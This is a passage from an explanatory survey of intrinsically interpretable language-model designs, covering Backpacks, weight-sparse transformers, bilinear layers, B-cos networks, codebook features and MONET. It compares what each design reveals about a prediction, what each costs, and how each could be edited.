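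These limits seem to do little harm on ordinary text at the sizes tested in 2023, since the largest Backpack had practically the same perplexity as the transformer it was compared with. They may still hurt performance somewhat, because the variant with signed weights, which can leave the convex hull, did better than the original design. If the learned factor is the same in every context, this variant still can't count repetitions in the simplest case, because subtracting one set of weights from another leaves the total for each sense fixed.

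### Reading eight thousand terms

With a full-length context, a Backpack's prediction has 8,192 terms for each token in the vocabulary, or more than 400 million numbers in all. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's definition of a self-explaining model requires a small number of terms, so a Backpack doesn't qualify.

A shorter list can be misleading because the omitted terms can offset the listed ones. Suppose the ten largest terms add 3.0 to the log-odds of "she" against "he", while the other 8,182 contribute −0.00022 each on average. Together, the small terms subtract 1.8, so the total is 1.2. Someone who looks only at the top ten would overestimate the log-odds by a factor of 2.5, and no single omitted term would explain the difference.

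Grouping helps somewhat. One can add up the 16 senses of each token to get 512 numbers, or all tokens for each sense to get 16, and the totals remain exact. But grouping hides any cancellation within a group. If two senses of "nurse" contributed 2.0 and −2.0, the word would appear to have no effect, although removing either sense would change the prediction considerably.

Individual terms are also hard to interpret. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that their lists of top tokens show only a small part of what a sense can do. Five tokens are about 0.01 per cent of the vocabulary. Some lists fit no label, such as the top five for sense 9 of "science", which are "religion", "rology", "hydra", "religions" and "nec".

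Two of these five are word fragments, which pose another problem. Hewitt and colleagues expect a Backpack's interpretability to depend on the meaning of individual tokens, and they note that small pieces of words are hard to interpret even in English. They suspect the problem may be worse in languages where words have more internal structure.

Testing a label by intervention is more reliable than judging it from a list. Hewitt and colleagues did this for "when the nurse walked into the room". They gradually reduced sense 10 of "nurse" from full strength to zero and plotted how the most likely next words changed. This test shows how the vector affects a few words, but it can't provide a short description of 50,257 scores.

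### From log-odds to probabilities

Even a person who understands every term has to convert log-odds into probabilities. Adding 1 to the logit of one candidate always multiplies its odds by about 2.7, but the effect on its probability depends on the starting value.

| Probability before | Probability after adding 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% |
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 95% | 98% |

Even the AI specialists whom Dervovic and colleagues tested struggled to convert a logistic model's coefficients into changes in its output. When asked to choose how much the output would change, participants most often answered "don't know" and least often chose the correct answer. Most answers were correct when the coefficients acted directly on the probability.

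Participants were not very aware of the difference. Most said that neither kind of model was easier to use, and only one found the logistic models easier. The researchers therefore recommend giving people a way to check whether they have understood an explanation. The models in this survey had just two features and two outcomes, and people seem unlikely to do better with thousands of terms and 50,257 outcomes.

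For a language model, a program can do the conversion by removing a term, applying the softmax again and showing the probabilities before and after. This works for one term at a time, but it doesn't divide a probability among several terms, because each term's effect depends on which others are already in the sum, as with "nurse" and "said" in the pronoun example.

### Edits and generated text

An analyst can calculate exactly what a sense edit does for a given text, but when the model writes its own text, a small change can have large effects. If an edit has a 2% chance of changing the token drawn at each position, the chance of at least one change over 100 tokens is 87%. After the first change, the transformer processes a different context, so all later weights can differ, including those on words that nobody edited.

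In the MacBook experiment, for example, once the model had written "HP", the sense vectors of "HP" also contributed to the predictions, and the text went on to mention a "Linux-based computing strategy" and 32-inch machines with Intel processors. The formula for the edit does not guarantee any of these details. Every model that generates one token at a time has this problem, and the practical solution is to generate many texts and measure the results, as Hewitt and colleagues did when they steered the model towards a topic.

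### Is a Backpack inherently interpretable?

Gao and colleagues count Backpacks as intrinsically interpretable, but they point out that the field has no widely accepted way to measure whether such an explanation is complete or usable. They add that most evaluations rely on structural properties that don't guarantee clear meaning.

Hewitt and colleagues, who designed the Backpack, do not consider it inherently interpretable and believe that "no architecture is". In their view, each architecture provides tools that may or may not suit a particular goal. A Backpack guarantees how a sense vector enters a prediction, but how useful that guarantee is depends on how well the vectors have specialised for the kind of control someone wants.

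## How do designs that simplify the inner computation compare?

A Backpack ends in a readable sum, but the transformer that computes the sum's weights is as opaque as any other. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model that adds up contributions from concepts in a layer between the transformer and the output matrix, but its transformer is just as opaque. Other researchers have simplified the layers underneath so that an analyst can follow how the network computes its hidden state. They have removed most of the network's weights, replaced the nonlinear step with a multiplication, or rebuilt the network so that it acts as a single matrix on any given text.

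### Setting most weights to zero

In an ordinary transformer nearly every weight is nonzero, so each unit of a feed-forward step reads every entry of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers whose units have only a few connections each. (This is Leo Gao, not the Gao of the survey on intrinsic interpretability.) After every training update, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. The share they keep shrinks over the first half of training, until about one weight in a thousand is left in the sparsest models. They also set three quarters of the activations to zero.

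The models learned to continue Python code, with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. One of their components is a log-linear table with a number for every pair of tokens, about 4.2 million in all. The model adds the table's row for the most recent token to the logits. The researchers left this table dense because its meaning is simple and because, with it, the sparse layers don't have to memorise which tokens tend to follow each other.

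To measure how readable the rest is, they wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single units or single entries that a layer reads, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. During the search, they froze every node outside the circuit at its average value over the training text.

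Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. When the researchers froze only the circuit, performance on the circuit's task collapsed, so the rest of the network could not do the task without it.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first feed-forward step, one unit responds to both single and double opening marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it raises the logit of the matching mark. The analyst can therefore see what the head copied and why it attended to that position. Holding attention weights fixed hides the reason for the attention, as in the "Mr Dursley" example, and a Backpack's list of contributions also omits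 it.

Other circuits are less tidy. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, a model uses one head to average an "open bracket" signal over the context and a second to check whether the average is high enough. From this, the researchers worked out two ways to fool the model, and both succeeded. A very long list lowers the average, so the model closes a nested list with one bracket. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment raises the average, so the model closes a flat list with two. Long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability. The weakness comes from averaging, which also prevents a Backpack from counting repeated words. The simplified circuit uses six channels, but these have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the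 task in advance. Interpreting each of their three circuits took about a day of work.

### Do the circuits describe the whole model?

A pruned circuit might solve a task in a way that the full model does not. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results and presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's "true computations". Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also say that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. The bracket experiment is stronger evidence for that one circuit, because the failure on long lists occurred in the unpruned model.

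Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study one weight at a time, without pruning. They set a nonzero weight to zero, record where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model for a short rule that describes those places. For one weight, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". A weight passes their test if restoring it only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply recovers at most 25%. The rule may apply to no more than half of all positions, which excludes rules that are true almost everywhere.

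The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed on the text the language model used to write the rule, and the percentage that passed reliably across ten fresh samples.

| Model | Same text (%) | Fresh samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Pythia, 70M, an ordinary transformer | 12.0 | 0.4 |

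The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Sparsity raises the share of readable weights from 1.5% to 9.6%. The first column shows how easily a plausible rule for a dense model can be an accident of the sample. Even in the best model, 85% of the surviving weights fail. Some of them may have roles that the method can't describe, because its rules use only nearby tokens and can't express, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person. A rule that passes describes when a weight matters, but not what the weight does there.

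Small circuits may not require special training. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the feed-forward units of ordinary language models are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and they use the units directly to trace circuits. This doesn't conflict with the results for single weights, because a unit can be useful in a circuit even if nobody can explain the thousands of weights that feed into it.

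### The price of sparsity, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fast at multiplying full blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros save them almost no work. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they do not expect the method to produce models that compete with the best dense ones. Leo Gao also describes the need to train a new model as a drawback, in an online comment on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

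The researchers therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with a set of bridges, which are maps that translate internal vectors between the two models, in both directions, before each attention and feed-forward step. They trained for accurate translation, and also for predictions that match the dense model's when a computation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other.

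The bridges let an analyst change the value of a readable channel in the sparse model and translate that change for the dense model. Changing the channel for quote type made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second channel is strongly negative on lines that should end in a colon, such as those beginning with "while". Editing it on a line that ended in "return True" made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker. Both examples come from a four-layer model, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues call them preliminary.

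### Replacing the threshold with a product

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) remove the nonlinear function that makes feed-forward steps hard to analyse. Each unit of their bilinear layer has two weight vectors, w and v, and outputs the product

(w · x)(v · x).

Multiplying this out gives a sum with one term, wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ, for every pair of entries of the input x. A second matrix then combines the units, so any score computed from the layer's output is also a sum over pairs. For an output direction u, such as the difference between the output vectors of "she" and "he", one can collect the coefficients in a matrix Q and write the layer's contribution as

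xᵀQx = Σᵢ,ⱼ Qᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ.

This resembles an additive model with pairwise terms, except that the pairs are entries of a vector instead of words. With 512 entries there are 131,328 different pairs, too many to read. But since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are equal, Q can be made symmetric, and a symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …. In terms of these, all cross-terms disappear:

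xᵀQx = Σₖ λₖ (vₖ · x)².

In the "not good" example, the input has two entries, one for "not" and one for "good", each 1 if its word is present and 0 otherwise. To produce the interaction of −3.0, Q must have zeros on the diagonal and −1.5 in the other two places. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue −1.5, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1.5.

| Words present | First term | Second term | Sum |
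|---|---|---|---|
| not | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| good | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| not, good | −3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |

Either word alone activates both eigenvectors equally and the terms cancel. Together they activate only the first.

Pearce and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. They used sparse autoencoders to name the layer's inputs and outputs, and examined one output feature that makes words like "good" and "nice" more likely after a negation. The largest terms pair features for negation words with features that promote negative words such as "bad", and neither kind has much effect by itself. The matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and the two corresponding terms correlate at 0.66 with the feature's actual value. They say they cherry-picked this circuit, but across three language models with up to 16 layers, a single eigenvector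 gave an average correlation of about 0.65 when a feature was active, and for most features two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75.

The analyst can compute all this from the weights without running the model on any text. In a small bilinear network that recognises handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors look like pen strokes. The researchers used these eigenvectors to construct patterns that make the network misread images, again without running it.

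In experiments by Pearce and colleagues, bilinear layers reached the same loss as the usual kind when both had the same training time, and a slightly higher loss when both had the same amount of text. The formula is exact only for a single layer. A second bilinear layer multiplies results that are already products, so its output involves products of four entries of the original input. After 12 layers, the products involve 2¹² = 4,096 entries, even ignoring attention and normalisation. Below the last layer, an analyst also needs to know which directions to study. Pearce and colleagues take them from sparse autoencoders, which again raises the question of whether such features belong to the model.

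### A different matrix for every text

B-cos networks come from computer vision, and Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, adapted them to language. They start from the observation that many networks act on a given input x as a matrix plus a constant:

f(x) = W(x)x + b(x).

Both W and b depend on x. If b were always zero, one could split the output exactly among the tokens by multiplying each token's embedding by its part of W(x). A B-cos network has no constant terms, so nothing is left over. It also replaces each linear unit, w · x, with

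(ŵ · x) |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1),

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1 and B is a number that the designer chooses. For a given x the second factor is just a number, so the unit still multiplies x by a fixed vector. Chaining all the layers together gives one matrix for the whole network.

The factor is meant to make the contributions easier to read. With B = 1.5, the value the researchers mostly use, an input whose cosine with ŵ is 0.81 keeps 90% of its effect, while one with a cosine of 0.01 keeps 10%. Training has to align the weights with patterns that matter for the task to get strong responses, and irrelevant words end up with contributions near zero.

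This is the same kind of sum as in DecompX, but here the network was trained to have it. As with f(x) = x², the contributions need not predict the effect of changing the input, for example by removing a word. Wang and colleagues tested this on BERT classifiers by masking the words with the largest contributions and measuring how much the probability of the predicted answer fell. The table gives the average fall in percentage points, where a larger fall indicates a more faithful explanation.

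| Model and explanation | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT, best post-hoc method | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| B-cos BERT, best post-hoc method | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 |
| B-cos BERT, its own contributions | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

The researchers emphasise the difference between the first and last rows, which averages 14.6 points. The middle row suggests that part of this difference comes from the model. B-cos BERT seems to depend on fewer words, so masking them does more damage whichever method finds them. On B-cos BERT alone, the advantage of its own contributions is 8.7 points. In a second test, on texts stitched together from examples of different classes, these contributions did best on news and hate speech and came slightly behind Shapley values on film reviews (70.3 against 71.3).

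Five annotators also found the B-cos explanations easier to understand than those from three post-hoc methods. Explaining 100 film reviews with B-cos took 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.76 for DecompX and 37 for Shapley values.

Accuracy fell by about one point on two of the tasks and by 4.2 points on film reviews, from 94.1% to 89.9%. Extra pretraining after the conversion raised the film-review accuracy to 91.8%. A model that relies on fewer words can also rely more on the wrong ones. In the hate speech data, 49% of the test examples containing the word "black" carried the positive label. Ordinary BERT gave that label to 53% of them, B-cos BERT to 57%, and a version with B = 2.5 to 74%. The conversion made this problem worse, although the contributions make it easier to notice.

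These experiments cover only classifiers that read a whole text at once. The same algebra would apply to next-token logits, but the experiments don't measure how much accuracy a next-token predictor would lose.

### Codes, experts and the five principles

The survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues sorts interpretable language models by five principles, which provide a way to check whether these designs cover the field.

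| Principle | Idea | Examples in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | each operation has a clear mathematical meaning | additive models, self-explaining networks, B-cos |
| Concept alignment | internal variables match human concepts | concept bottlenecks, codebook features |
| Representational decomposability | separate parts of a vector carry separate information | Backpack |
| Explicit modularisation | a router sends each input to a few modules | MONET and other mixtures of experts |
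| Latent sparsity | training leaves few connections or units active | weight-sparse transformers, gated units |

Bilinear layers are gated units without the gate's nonlinear function, so they could go in the last row, but their algebra makes them readable, so they fit the first row at least as well. Grouping designs by principle also doesn't separate readable sums from readable computations, since the first row contains both. A concept bottleneck, in the second row, is a layer that rebuilds the hidden state from labelled concepts before the model makes its prediction. Codebook features and MONET change the layers underneath.

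Codebook features, which Tamkin and others proposed in 2024, replace a network's continuous hidden states with combinations of a few vectors, called codes, from a learned list. An analyst can then describe a state by naming its active codes. Nobody has to label the codes beforehand, because the network learns them from the next-token loss and a penalty for inaccurate reconstruction. Sparse autoencoders also use a learned list of vectors, but in a codebook model the rest of the network has learned to work with the codes, so no separate error term is needed. Gao, Meng and colleagues note that the evidence comes from fairly small models and few tasks.

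MONET, from 2025, divides the feed-forward steps into hundreds of thousands of small experts, in the hope that each will handle one recognisable topic or pattern. Storing that many separate networks would be impractical, so MONET builds them from shared parts. For instance, two lists of 512 parts can be paired in 262,144 ways. A router selects a few experts for each token, and an analyst can see which ones. With so many experts, training becomes sensitive to the router, which may overuse some and neglect others. Both designs show which experts or codes took part in a prediction, but what happens inside an expert, or between one set of codes and the next, still needs a separate explanation.

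### The nurse's pronoun in each design

Suppose a model gives "she" a higher probability than "he" after "My nurse said that". Hewitt and colleagues studied this kind of preference in the Backpack by scaling down sense 10 of profession nouns. No one has run a similar experiment on the other designs, so we have to compare them based on how they work.

A Backpack shows what each sense of "nurse" added to a prediction, and editing a sense vector shifts predictions in the same direction in every context. But it doesn't show why "nurse" received the weight it did.

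A weight-sparse model might handle the choice of pronoun as it handles quotation marks. One channel would mark "nurse" as a person the pronoun could refer to, another would carry the association with "she", and an attention head would use the first to find the noun and copy the second. The analyst could then follow the association from the noun to the pronoun. Setting the weight between "nurse" and the second channel to zero would remove this route in all contexts. But other routes may exist, and the effect passes through nonlinear steps, so its size would have to be measured. It is unknown whether the circuit would be this clean for English pronouns, since all 20 tasks concern Python and more complex behaviour already produced messier circuits.

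If the network ends with a bilinear layer, the analyst can use the difference between the output vectors of "she" and "he" to compute the eigenvectors that matter for this choice before seeing any text. One of them might respond when a feature for nursing coincides with a feature for an expected pronoun. The analyst can cancel the term for an eigenvector vₖ with eigenvalue λₖ exactly by adding a unit whose two weight vectors both equal vₖ and whose output vector is −λₖ u/‖u‖², where u is the difference between the two words' output vectors. In every context, the new unit then subtracts λₖ(vₖ · x)² from the layer's contribution to the log-odds, apart from normalisation. The edit would also affect any other word that activates the same eigenvector, such as "midwife", and it leaves earlier layers and attention unchanged.

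A B-cos model would divide the log-odds among the tokens in "My nurse said that". Unlike direct logit attribution, this division includes everything the layers do to a token's embedding. But the number assigned to "nurse" applies only to this sentence. No parameter stores it, so the analyst couldn't edit it and would have to recompute it for "My nurse, John, said that".

With codebook features or MONET, the analyst could look for a code or an expert that is active on "nurse" and switch it off. This would affect every text where that code or expert is active, including texts about other professions that share it. The analyst would have to run an experiment to find out how the model's pronoun predictions change.

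| Design | What was added | How it was computed | Edit across contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | exact, per word and sense | hidden in the weights | yes, with a known direction |
| Weight-sparse transformer | exact for the word-pair table | yes, where the circuit is small and faithful | possible, effect must be measured |
| Bilinear layers | exact, per eigenvector of one layer | one layer at a time | exact within one layer |
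| B-cos | exact, per token of one text | layers merged into one matrix | no |
| Codebook features, MONET | not per word | which codes or experts were active | possible, effect must be measured |

A designer could combine these approaches by using sparse or bilinear layers in the network that computes a Backpack's weights. The sense vectors would show what "nurse" added, and a readable circuit might show why its weight was high. Sparse layers would require much more compute, on top of the depth that a Backpack already gives up. Bilinear layers would require far less compute than sparse ones, but attention and the stacking of layers would remain difficult to follow.
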